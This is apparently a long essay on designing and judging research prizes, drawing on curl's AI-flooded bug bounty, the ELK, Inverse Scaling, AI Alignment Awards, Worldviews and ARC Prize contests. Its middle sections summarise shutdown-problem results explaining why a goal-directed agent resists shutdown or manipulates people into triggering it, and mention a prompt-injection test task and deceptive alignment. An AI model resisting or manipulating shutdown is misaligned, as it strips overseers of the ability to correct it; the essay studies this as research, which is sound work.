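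Holtman's own list had gaps because he had last searched the literature thoroughly in 2019 and left out papers he had heard of but not read. No single expert can be sure that an idea is new, so before paying a large award, a panel could send a short description of the idea to two or three specialists with different views and ask whether they had seen it before. Entrants could also name the closest existing work they know and explain the difference in a paragraph. Newcomers will often miss something, and the judges shouldn't penalize them for it, but anyone who deliberately restates a paper would have to name it or lie.

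### Machine-written entries and small prizes

The case for paying Ben depends on whether he did the thinking himself. An AI model can now write a fluent entry in minutes, and the person who submits it may not know that the idea came from a paper in the model's training data. The same entry can then be both a copy and a restatement, even though the entrant believes the idea is original.

The best evidence of how this affects small payments comes from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, started one in 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg, curl's founder, reports that the program paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The average was about $1,150, close to the $1,000 honorable mentions in ELK.

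In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. From 2025 the rate fell below 5%, and the maintainers ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. Stenberg blamed AI-generated reports, a decline in the quality of human-written ones, and a tendency to exaggerate small flaws.

CoClaw relays figures Stenberg gave in July 2025, when three or four people typically spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on a report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. At a 15% success rate, the team reads about seven reports for every real vulnerability, which takes 10 to 80 hours. At 5% it reads 20, which takes 30 to 240 hours. The bounty could easily be the smaller part of the cost.

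The maintainers had tried milder measures. According to LWN, they added a form asking whether people had used AI, but people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banning offenders didn't work well because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Stenberg also rejected an entry fee, because handling international payments and refunds would create work and some people with real findings would be kept out. A contest that only asks entrants to disclose AI use would probably get about the same result as curl's form.

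Removing the money seemed to work at first. In a post about moving curl's reporting system back to its old platform, Stenberg wrote that the flood had largely stopped, though he thought the change of platform might be part of the reason. But by April 2026, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, even with no bounty. Almost all of them showed signs of AI use, but the share describing real vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%. In *The pressure*, a later 2026 post, he wrote that the team was receiving more than one report a day and struggling to keep up with work that was mostly worth doing.

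This makes it hard to say how much of the 2025 problem came from the money and how much from worse AI tools. Stenberg suspected that money explained much of it, but other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had not seen a similar increase in reports by then. A flood of reports can clearly happen without money. Better-quality reports don't remove the problem of known ideas either. Stenberg noticed that the team now received duplicates in far more detail than people would have written. A judge could once treat a careful, detailed entry as a sign that somebody had worked on it alone.

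Other bounty programs still received low-quality reports. Google's open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* adds that Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, though Intel did not confirm that AI was the reason.

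Google directed people to a program that pays for security improvements. The curl project had fewer problems with proposed code than with reports because, Stenberg explained, about 200 automated checks run on a code change before anyone has to look at it. A conceptual prize has no such checks, so its judges have to read every entry.

Small prizes can be profitable for careless entrants even when judges are quite good. Suppose an entry costs $2 in time and computing to generate and submit, and the lowest tier pays $1,000. The entrant profits on average if the judges mistakenly pay for more than one worthless entry in 500. If the lowest tier pays $5,000, that threshold falls to one in 2,500. The ELK limit on what one person could earn from several proposals helps only if the organizers know who the entrants are.

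A short conversation before payment would help more. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* describes how Stenberg's follow-up questions exposed people who didn't understand their own reports, because they pasted his questions into an AI model and sent back its overlong answers. Doing that is harder in a live call. A half-hour call for each of the 56 ELK awards would have taken 28 hours and given the center direct evidence of the understanding it wanted to pay for. Someone who used AI heavily but could defend the idea would still pass, as they should. The calls wouldn't reduce the initial reading, so the organizers might still need to ask for a one-page outline first.

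A funder that wants only ideas has less reason to care who wrote them, but it shouldn't pay $1,000 for something it could have generated itself. Before launch, it can give the problem to several AI models, collect the methods they propose most often, and publish counterexamples to those methods with the rest of the list. It would have to repeat this each round, because a newer model may make more progress on the problem.

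## Paying for failures that teach something

Entrants can also produce the kind of counterexamples that a funder publishes to keep out known ideas. A useful failure is an entry that doesn't work but shows why a whole class of approaches fails. It can be worth more to researchers than a vague proposal that nobody has managed to refute.

### A test for a useful failure

A useful failure has to rule out more than the one method the entrant tried. Other people must be able to check the entrant's explanation of why the method failed. The result should also change what a competent researcher would try next.

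Suppose an entrant trains an ELK reporter on a small model for a month, gets wrong answers, and honestly writes this up. The cause could be a bug, too little data or a bad method, so readers learn almost nothing about other methods from the failure.

By contrast, the Alignment Research Center gave entrants a general argument that passes the test. Training methods score a model's outputs, and the center warned that a breaker would probably imagine a reporter that chooses its answers to get the best score, whether or not they are true. The argument threatens every method that scores answers, and anyone can check it against a particular one by asking which answers would score best. The next entrant also learns what to add, either a reason why a model wouldn't learn to do this or a reason why the method would work even if it did.

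An argument can meet two of the conditions and still be worth little. For example, it is easy to show that no honest reporter can reveal a fact the predictor never worked out. This result covers every method, but it changes nobody's plans because nobody working on ELK expected otherwise. An experienced researcher's feeling that a whole approach is hopeless might change many people's plans, but others can't check it.

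The ELK rules allowed for useful failures by accepting a broad idea if it came with a new counterexample to the whole category. Vagueness does less harm there because the counterexample has to defeat every version of the idea. New counterexamples could also raise a prize above the minimum. The Alignment Research Center later reported that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before.

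People had already been offering ideas along with their refutations. For example, one of the people who suggested the known strategy of having the model predict what hypothetical extra sensors would show also included a counterexample. An early award winner still defended that strategy in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. A judge who pays for a refutation should therefore examine it as skeptically as a proposed solution.

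### Snyder's impossibility result

In the shutdown contest run by AI Alignment Awards, Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two desirable requirements conflict. He published the full proof under the name Audere in May 2023, as *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*.

An AI agent with a goal can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Indifference methods try to remove that reason while the agent otherwise pursues its goal well. Let *U* be the agent's utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how well it serves the goal, and let *X* be the event that the agent should be indifferent to. Snyder's two conditions apply to any pair of actions *A* and *B*:

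- **Sane pure bets.** If P(*X* | *A*) = P(*X* | *B*) and E(*U* | *A*) > E(*U* | *B*), the agent prefers *A*. When two actions make shutdown equally likely, it takes the one with more expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If E(*U* | *A*, *X*) > E(*U* | *B*, *X*) and E(*U* | *A*, not *X*) > E(*U* | *B*, not *X*), the agent prefers *A*. When one action is better if shutdown happens and also better if it doesn't, the agent takes that action, whatever the two actions do to the chance of shutdown.

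The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent can bet on the outcome but should be indifferent to who wins. It sends its bet by a courier, an eloquent pacifist who will try to persuade the king of whichever country he visits to surrender. That country then has only a 10% chance of winning. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

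| Action | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| NS: go to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| SS: go to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| SN: go to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

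The two conditions fix four preferences:

1. The agent prefers NS to NN by sane pure bets, because Northland's chance is 10% either way and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
2. It prefers SS to NS by weak indifference, because SS pays 0.1 more whoever wins.
3. It prefers SN to SS by sane pure bets, because Northland's chance is 90% either way and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
4. It prefers NN to SN by weak indifference, because NN pays 0.1 more whoever wins.

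The agent therefore prefers NS to NN, SS to NS, SN to SS, and NN to SN. Someone could charge it a small fee for each of these four swaps and leave it with its original bet and less money. Snyder also shows that a similar set of four actions exists for any utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes the same.

An ordinary agent that maximizes *U* avoids the circle by violating weak indifference. It prefers NS to SS, although SS pays more whoever wins, because sending the courier to Northland makes its bet on Southland likely to succeed. A reader of the proof restated this in terms of shutdown. Southland's victory corresponds to shutdown, a visit to Northland to alarming behavior that leads people to shut the system down, and a bet on Southland to work that people can interrupt without loss. The agent that chooses NS therefore does interruptible work and behaves alarmingly, which probably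 gets it shut down. Indifference should prevent this kind of manipulation.

Violating the other condition also has a drawback. In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that the agent would expect the same utility whether or not anyone pressed the shutdown button. Snyder points out that such an agent would accept terrible bets that nobody will press the button. It would risk a million paperclips to gain one, even if someone was almost certain to press the button and the bet didn't affect whether they did.

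#### What readers disputed

Several readers questioned whether the two conditions are desirable. One said that a corrigible agent should want to shut down when its users want it to, so indifference is the wrong aim. Another compared careful research on improving human intelligence with releasing a virus that improves it but also makes people love the AI. If neither is likely to lead to shutdown and the virus gets results sooner, sane pure bets favors the virus.

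A third reader suggested tossing a coin to choose between NS and SN. This is a good option here, since the mixture has an expected utility of 0.8 whoever wins, and neither condition makes the agent prefer any of the four original actions to it. But the conditions still fix the same preferences between those four, so an agent choosing between two of them at a time still has the same circular preferences.

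The coin toss doesn't break the proof, and the other two readers disputed only what to conclude from the proof. Anyone with the table can check every step in a few minutes. Snyder recommends looking for agents that violate one or both conditions in limited, harmless ways, instead of proposing agents and being surprised when they fail. Soares, who judged the entry, similarly expected researchers to use the result by asking which condition each new proposal gives up and why. The entry meets all three parts of the test.

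### Thornley's theorems and the assumption to give up

Elliott Thornley won $16,000, the largest award in the contest, for an entry that combined a negative result with a proposal. He wanted agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Soares and colleagues had shown that this is difficult for agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley proved two theorems suggesting that it is difficult even for agents that meet weaker conditions. Roughly, the more useful such an agent is, the more situations in which it tries to control the button. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) describes a similar trade-off with patience.

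An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore break at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, Thornley asked whether anyone could build an agent that breaks it and whether that would help. He concluded that the most promising one to give up was completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose an AI system writes reports until someone shuts it down. In outcome *X* it shuts down on day 3 with 10 reports, in *Y* on day 8 with 40, and in *Y*+ on day 8 with 41. It should prefer *Y*+ to *Y*, or it isn't doing its job. It should also have no preference between *X* and either of the others, or it will have a reason to influence when people shut it down. With complete preferences, having no preference means being indifferent. But an agent that is indifferent between *X* and *Y*, and between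 *X* and *Y*+, should also be indifferent between *Y* and *Y*+, so it would not care about the extra report.

Without completeness, the agent can have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after one option gets slightly better. It then prefers 41 reports to 40 when the shutdown date is the same, but has no preference between shutdown on day 3 and shutdown on day 8. Thornley proposes creating such gaps between any two outcomes in which the button is pressed at different times.

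To train an agent this way, Thornley would put it in the same environment repeatedly and reward it for choosing evenly between outcomes. Over ten attempts, five early shutdowns and five late ones would earn more reward than one early and nine late. This may not produce the right kind of agent. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* distinguishes choosing at random from lacking a preference in the sense that matters here, where the agent won't give up either option to get the other. An agent could learn to split its choices evenly and still give something up to change the shutdown date in a new situation. Thornley called the training method speculative and thought that agents might lose these gaps in their preferences as they became more capable.

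The theorems pass the test without the training method. They cover a large class of agents, mathematicians can check them, and they give researchers a list of assumptions to consider giving up. They don't show that completeness is the right assumption to drop; that depends on Thornley's further arguments. Soares praised the entry for dividing the problem into smaller assumptions and arguing about which to weaken. He wanted it to be shorter and to say more about the consequences of breaking the standard axioms of expected utility. His published comment doesn't mention the training method, so the method may have had little to do with the award.

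Judges should not assume every formal negative result is this useful. *Only a Hack Can Solve the Shutdown Problem*, another submission to the contest, formally defines an ad hoc construction, or "hack", and claims that every solution must come from one. It also presents a simple hack that solves the problem as formalized. Even if the proof is correct, its effect on later research depends on whether the definition covers only constructions that researchers have good reason to avoid. If it also covers acceptable designs, researchers can keep using those designs.

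### Ruthenis: a result or a person?

Thane Ruthenis also won $11,000 in the contest on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. He argued that training tends to produce an "upstream correlate" of the intended goal, something that usually leads to it. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they acquired a love for their children. He also suspected that each value a system learns depends on the values it has already learned, so researchers would have to predict the process step by step.

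The entry offered a mathematical framework for upstream correlates and the beginnings of one for this dependence on order. Ruthenis hoped that a better version would let researchers calculate how to train a system to have the values they want. AI Alignment Awards published two limits he had identified himself: the process may be too sensitive to random noise to predict, and even a perfect method would control only the system's basic urges, not the values it reaches after thinking about morality.

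The judge John Wentworth wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes". But he praised the author's unusually strong grasp of upstream correlates, a part of the alignment problem that most people understand less well.

Unlike Snyder's entry, this one doesn't pass the test. Ruthenis gave reasons why his method might fail, but he didn't show that it must fail or that similar methods would. The second limit he describes comes closest to passing, because it applies to any method that shapes only early values. But it depends on how a future system would reflect on morality, which nobody can check yet.

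The other awards in the same contest suggest that the judges were paying for understanding. Wentworth thought Paul de Font-Reaulx's entry had a new and interesting idea but little technical development, and it won $5,000. Another judge, Richard Ngo, thought Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa's rough entry had ideas that could be promising, and it won $6,000. The entry with the proposal that its judge considered unpromising won as much as those two combined. This pattern fits rewarding the person better than rewarding the result, though three short comments by two judges can't establish how the panel set the amounts.

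That was a legitimate thing to buy, since AI Alignment Awards wanted to find people who could become alignment researchers. But the winners' announcement described the prizes as being for "novel contributions". An entrant who believed that description might reasonably ask why Font-Reaulx's new idea was worth less than half as much.

A judge can separate paying for the work from paying for the entrant's promise by imagining that the entry came from a senior researcher who doesn't need to be discovered. Snyder's proof would be worth the same to the field. Ruthenis's entry would be worth much less to the funder, though a clear account of a poorly understood problem would still help readers. If the judges would value an entry that much less, they should say that they are paying for promise. They could also split the award between the work and support for the entrant's next project. Someone with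 the same ability but a less interesting first attempt would then know what the judges were looking for.

### Weak ideas that entrants refute themselves

If contests pay for refutations, people may invent bad ideas just to refute them. Suppose an entrant proposes rewarding an ELK reporter for long answers, then shows that the human simulator can also give long answers. The counterexample is correct, defeats the whole category, and may be new. But it changes nobody's plans, because no competent researcher would have tried the method.

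Several of the ELK rules limited this. Counterexamples had to be new, so nobody could win money by attaching a listed objection to a new idea. The cap on one person's earnings from several proposals left little reason to submit ten refuted ideas. The judges could also reject an entry like Priya's at their discretion, although entrants find discretion harder to predict than a written rule.

AI Alignment Awards had a different safeguard. Anyone who proposed a solution to the shutdown problem had to explain how it addressed the core difficulties in the 2015 paper and how it might fail. A deliberately weak idea would have trouble with the first part. But entrants could also submit a new difficulty without a solution, and this requirement did not apply to those entries.

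A funder could close that gap by requiring every refutation to name its target: a published proposal, a requirement researchers have stated, or a method several people have independently suggested. Snyder's proof would easily qualify because it applies to requirements in the 2015 paper. However, this rule favors targets the judges already care about. As first author of the paper that both Snyder and Thornley built on, Soares was well qualified to check their work but also unusually likely to find it interesting. A second judge from outside that line of research could help assess whether a refutation would change anyone's plans.

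The amounts also matter, because entrants discover flaws in ideas they sincerely believed in. Suppose someone finds a new counterexample to their own ELK proposal just before submitting it. If they hide it and the judges find it, the proposal still earns $5,000, because breaking it took a new counterexample. If the judges miss it, the entrant might win $50,000. Paying only $5,000 for reporting the flaw therefore gives the entrant no financial reason to report it.

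Suppose an entry with an unreported flaw earns $50,000 if the judges miss the flaw and $5,000 if they find it. If reporting the flaw earns $10,000, hiding it pays better on average only when the judges have more than a one-in-nine chance of missing it. If reporting it earns $20,000, that chance has to be more than one in three. The ELK rules allowed payments of this size for reported flaws but did not promise them. A funder who wants honest reports of failure should promise in advance to pay more for a flaw the entrant reports than for one the judges find.

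## Withholding the top prize and keeping promises

A promised prize changes what entrants do only if they believe it will be paid, and they have the most reason to doubt that the top prize will be.

Before a contest opens, a funder wants a high bar for the top prize so that people work hard to clear it. Once the entries are in, a high bar can't make anyone work harder, and the funder has an awkward choice if the best entry falls short. If it pays the top prize anyway, people learn that the funder doesn't enforce its bar and put less work into the next contest. If it pays nothing, it looks like it is acting in bad faith, because outsiders can't easily tell a strict judge from a funder that never meant to pay. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the funder would do better if it could bind itself in advance to a decision it will later want to change.

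Suppose the top prize is $100,000, and an entrant called Mara has a promising entry that misses the bar. Another 60 hours of work would give her a 5% chance of clearing it. If near misses earn $10,000, those hours are worth 5% × $90,000, or $4,500, which is $75 an hour. If the funder has a reputation for relenting and pays $60,000 for a near miss, the same hours are worth only 5% × $40,000, or $2,000, which is about $33 an hour, so Mara will probably submit the entry as it is.

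Suppose near misses earn $10,000 again, but Mara suspects that the judges would find an excuse to withhold the top prize from one deserving entry in three. Her 60 hours are then worth $3,000, or $50 an hour. A prize of $70,000 that she trusted completely would motivate her just as much, so her doubt in effect takes $30,000 off the top prize's value as an incentive.

### What the Inverse Scaling Prize offered and paid

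The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, offered up to $250,000. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the pool consisted of one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The organizers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prize. They paid $55,000 in total and left $195,000 unspent.

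McKenzie and colleagues count 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second. The announcements at the time gave lower figures: 43 for the first round and "over 80 unique submissions" for the two rounds combined. Revised entries probably explain much of the difference, since people could improve a first-round task and submit it again. If the total is 99, about one entry in nine won a prize; if it is just over 80, about one in seven did.

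After the first round, the Inverse Scaling Prize announced four third prizes and said that the grand prize and all second prizes were still available. Two of the four winning teams then improved their datasets. One added new kinds of grammatical mistakes for the model to copy without correcting, and the other added words redefined to mean their opposites. The organizers accepted both updates but kept both tasks at third prize.

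When the second round ended, the Inverse Scaling Prize organizers said they had not found "the kind of robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would have justified a grand prize. McKenzie and colleagues later said the main reason was the lack of demonstrated real-world consequences. They believed many winning tasks pointed to such consequences, but nobody had yet shown this in a strongly compelling way.

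The measured results came closer to the grand prize standard than one would guess from the payments. In one winning task, Modus Tollens, a model reads that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It must say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. Accuracy fell sharply with size in every model series the organizers tested during the contest, from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. The grand prize required a clear fall across all the models tested, so the task may have met that part of the rubric. It missed the grand prize at least partly because of the judges' opinion of its importance.

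That opinion was defensible. One reader of the results pointed out that the correct answer to every Modus Tollens question was "yes", so a model that had merely learned to answer "no" would get them all wrong. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Another reader tried the prompt injection task, in which a model must copy or capitalize a sentence that contains an instruction, without obeying the instruction. A newer OpenAI model failed on the published example but succeeded once the reader changed the sentence's first letter to lower case, and a funder would not want to pay $100,000 for a failure that is so easy to remove.

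The decision to withhold the second prizes is harder to defend. McKenzie and colleagues write that no task met the criteria for a grand or second prize, and refer to the rubric. The rubric in their paper has columns for entries that win no prize, accepted tasks, and grand prize winners, but none for second prizes. The five second prizes, worth $100,000 in total, therefore had no separate published criteria, and an entrant whose task exceeded the minimum on strength and generality could reasonably have expected $20,000. The organizers may have applied a consistent standard in private, but nobody else could check it.

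Readers who commented on the final results discussed the tasks, not the unpaid prize money. This is only weak evidence that withholding the prizes did no harm, because people who had lost interest in the contest would have had little reason to comment.

### Did larger models show that the organizers were right?

One reader of the first-round results noticed a kink in many of the curves and wondered whether larger models would reverse the trend. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this with Google's PaLM series, whose largest model was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 winning tasks, performance fell as the models grew, then rose again at the largest size. On one it rose throughout, and on four it kept falling.

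Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier task that can distract a model. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the easy task and so give confident wrong answers, while the largest models can ignore it. The table compares the results during the contest with those from PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Task | Models tested in the contest | PaLM and GPT-4 |
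|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% | The two largest PaLM models partly recovered; GPT-4 was nearly perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Most fell below chance | The largest PaLM model and GPT-4 did well |
| Into the Unknown: choose which new fact would help answer a question | All ended below chance | PaLM kept getting worse; GPT-4 did well |
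| Memo Trap: end a famous quotation with a different word | Accuracy fell with size in most series | PaLM recovered slightly; GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Prompt Injection | Larger models improved, then got worse | PaLM got worse with size |

These results support the decision to withhold the top prize more than they support the organizers' reason for it. If the organizers had paid $100,000 for Modus Tollens as a flaw that grows with scale, the award would soon have looked like a mistake given GPT-4's results. But they withheld the prize because nobody had demonstrated serious consequences. The rubric did not require a trend to continue in models that didn't exist yet, and no judge could have tested whether it would.

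A reversal is some indirect evidence that a task was less important than it looked, because a failure that disappears in the largest models matters less to the people who will use them. This applies to Modus Tollens and Hindsight Neglect but not to Memo Trap, where GPT-4 was still below chance. Wei and colleagues warn that a reversed trend doesn't mean a model has solved the task, because the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

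Entrants could also cite the reversals to argue for larger prizes. McKenzie and colleagues say that the winning tasks helped researchers discover that trends could reverse, and they conclude that trends in smaller models are a less reliable guide to larger ones than people had thought. This finding bears on how developers predict the behavior of their next models, but no entrant earned more than $5,000 for contributing to it. The organizers could hardly have paid for it at the time, since much of the evidence arrived after the contest closed. A funder that wants to reward results like this could hold back some money for a second review a year later, but it would have to state this in the rules.

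### What AI Alignment Awards advertised and paid

AI Alignment Awards put $100,000 in the title of its announcement. It promised prizes of up to that amount in the summary at the top of the post, but immediately warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000, with larger prizes only for exceptional submissions.

According to the winners' post by AI Alignment Awards, the two contests received 118 submissions and paid seven final prizes:

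- Three prizes for work on unintended goals, of $11,000, $6,000 and $5,000, came to $22,000.
- Four prizes for work on the shutdown problem, of $16,000, $11,000, $6,000 and $6,000, came to $39,000.

The total was $61,000 before honorable mentions. The post counts five honorable mentions of $1,000 each but lists six recipients, one of them anonymous, so the full amount was either $66,000 or $67,000.

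Every prize was within the range given in the warning, so anyone who had read the announcement carefully had no grounds for complaint. But many people may not have seen the announcement. The organizers asked readers to forward a ready-made message to student mailing lists and discussion groups, which offered "up to $100,000 to anyone who can make progress" on alignment problems and left out the warning. The newcomers the contest most wanted to reach were the most likely to see only the $100,000 figure.

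The outdated rules that the organizers had posted by mistake promised more, guaranteeing at least three final prizes of at least $5,000 each for every problem, or at least $30,000 in total. The seven prizes the organizers eventually paid would have satisfied this guarantee, so keeping it would have cost them nothing extra, and entrants would have known that somebody was certain to be paid.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the $100,000 was ever available. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, lists a grant of $75,000 over 18 months to AI Alignment Awards, which is less than one top prize. But it says it updated the amount in January 2024, about six months after the results, and doesn't give the earlier figure. The original grant may have been much larger, and there may have been other funding. An organizer can avoid this uncertainty by stating at launch that the full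 amount is available and who is holding it.

### The objection to the panel

Some people objected to the arrangement before anyone had won. In the comments under the announcement, a machine learning researcher whom the organizers addressed as Jan praised the choice of problems but thought the panel would look very strange to his colleagues. He skimmed the four judges' publication records and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among them. He wrote that an outsider would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find a single senior researcher who took its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman was replying to this comment when he predicted that the contest would look suspect to established researchers.

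Both worried about people who couldn't assess the judges directly and would rely on credentials instead. Neither accused the judges of being unfair or incompetent.

The organizers answered that very few researchers had thought hard about these two problems, and that the panel included the first author of the founding paper on each. Several machine learning researchers had given feedback before the launch, and none had called the contest extremely weird. The organizers also said that established researchers were not the main audience. Jan was not convinced. He guessed that more than 60% of his lab would react as he had described, and pointed out that adding a judge or two was an easy fix. The organizers invited him to suggest names.

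Jan and Bowman were probably right about how it looked, and the organizers were probably right that outsiders with better credentials would have judged these entries less well. Both problems get worse when the top prize goes unpaid. Someone who doesn't trust the panel has no reason to trust its opinion that no entry was exceptional. A contest that advertises $100,000 and pays at most $16,000 therefore suffers most of the reputational harm a large prize can cause, without the benefit of having awarded one.

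Paying a large sum to the wrong person would have been worse still. One of the seven prizes went to a team that had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. The paper's first author, Ethan Perez, was an advisor to the prize project. The organizers disclosed this and divided the $6,000 among his three teammates. That was reasonable for $6,000, but if the team had won $100,000, a sceptical outsider might have asked why an advisor's team could enter at all.

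Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize at the time, said it raised some of the same concerns. He thought its more precise rubric, larger and more diverse panel, and additional outside reviewers partly addressed them. These features may have made the third prizes easier to defend. The judges still withheld the higher prizes largely over importance, the part of the rubric that depends most on who is judging.

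### A contest that had to pay

The Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest ranked its entries, so the question of withholding the top prize did not arise. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, launched the contest in March 2023 to find considerations that might change its views about when very powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest received 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft) lists two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000, for a total of $225,000.

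Even the smallest of these was larger than any prize in the ELK contest. The winners also argued for very different things. One first-prize essay argued, based on financial markets, that investors do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. One second-prize essay put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default.

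Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and sometimes liked an essay because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. He could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. Admitting this does little harm in a ranked contest, where another panel would have paid the same money to other people, but in a contest that had withheld $100,000, it would mean that another panel might have paid it.

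The disadvantage of ranking is that the funder has to award all six prizes even if it learns nothing from any of the winning entries. The contest may not have attracted the strongest work on its question. Alongside the six prizes, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which people had debated and estimated existential risks. It called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI, although they were not part of the contest.

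The separate award did let Open Philanthropy recognize that work without changing the ranking. A funder with a threshold prize could likewise leave the top prize unpaid and give a separately named award to a valuable entry that misses the threshold. It should be careful about the recipient, though. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute.

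### A threshold that anyone can check

Withholding a prize causes much less trouble when a computer calculates the score, as in ARC Prize's contests on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. In the first two versions, an AI system must find the rule that turns one colored grid into another from a few example pairs, then apply it to a new grid. The contests measure the systems' capabilities, not their alignment.

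Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 contest. The best scored 24% on the private puzzles. The grand prize required a far higher score, so withholding it did not depend on a panel's judgment, and it remained unclaimed after its second year. The organizers still paid $50,000 to the five highest-scoring teams and $75,000 for the three best papers. Because the papers were unusually good, they also added five runners-up, and the ones listed in the report received $2,500 each.

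The organizers also kept their promise to offer the grand prize again, but they changed the rule for winning it in 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a page written before the contest opened, explains that the grand prize will go to the top score, however low, because this is the benchmark's last year in an official competition on Kaggle, which hosts the contest. Of the $700,000 on offer, $500,000 is guaranteed to the five best teams, including $425,000 for first place. The other $200,000 is a bonus for the first eligible solution to reach 85% accuracy.

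This means a team might win $425,000 for a system that solves a third of the puzzles. The 85% bar still matters because the organizers announced the change in advance and kept a separate bonus for clearing it. If they had lowered the bar after seeing the scores, teams in their next contest would have expected them to do it again.

First place depends on publishing the code, passing an interview and using an acceptable type of solution, but the page doesn't explain who gets the $425,000 if the winning team fails one of those conditions. The organizers also "intend to roll this forward to 2027" if nobody earns the $200,000 bonus, but this is the last year of the competition on that benchmark. Future entrants can't tell which contest would offer the money or whether the organizers have committed to rolling it over.

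The 2026 results are not out yet. ARC Prize will accept submissions until November 2 and plans to announce the winners on December 4. Two entrants, Case and Danger, report a score of 31.53% in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. That score is from the contest's leaderboard, which uses a different set of puzzles from the final scoring. They combined their own program with the system that won in 2025, which they could use because prizewinners have to publish their code. The 2025 winner had itself built on a leading 2024 system. Paying for scores well below the top prize's threshold has given later teams code to build on, which makes a carried-over prize more likely to be won.

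Systems outside the contest have done much better because they don't have to obey its limits. Contest entries run without internet access on restricted hardware, and the 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues verified that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in a program that made it repeatedly check and revise its answers, reached 54% in late 2025 at $31 per puzzle, over twice the winner's score at 155 times the cost. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with unfamiliar games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000.

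These scores don't show that the organizers are withholding the money unfairly. In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the required accuracy had become mainly an engineering problem, while doing so cheaply still needed new scientific ideas. The cost limit directs the prize toward the problem they consider unsolved. Without it, the grand prize would be more likely to go to the team that could afford the most computing power.

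ARC Prize has also started paying entrants before a contest ends. Its 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 offered two milestone prizes for the best open-source systems at fixed dates. The first, worth $37,500, went to the top three entries as of June 30 (ARC Prize, 2026). Paying some entrants partway through gives the others evidence that the contest will pay at the end. The organizers of a conceptual prize could do this too, as the Alignment Research Center did when it paid its first group of ELK winners.

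### Announced and paid amounts

| Contest | Entries | Largest prize on offer | Largest prize paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize, 2022 | 197 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | 118 | $100,000 | $16,000 | $66,000 or $67,000 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $225,000 |
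| ARC Prize, 2025 | 15,154, plus 90 papers | Grand prize, unclaimed | $50,000 | About $137,500 |
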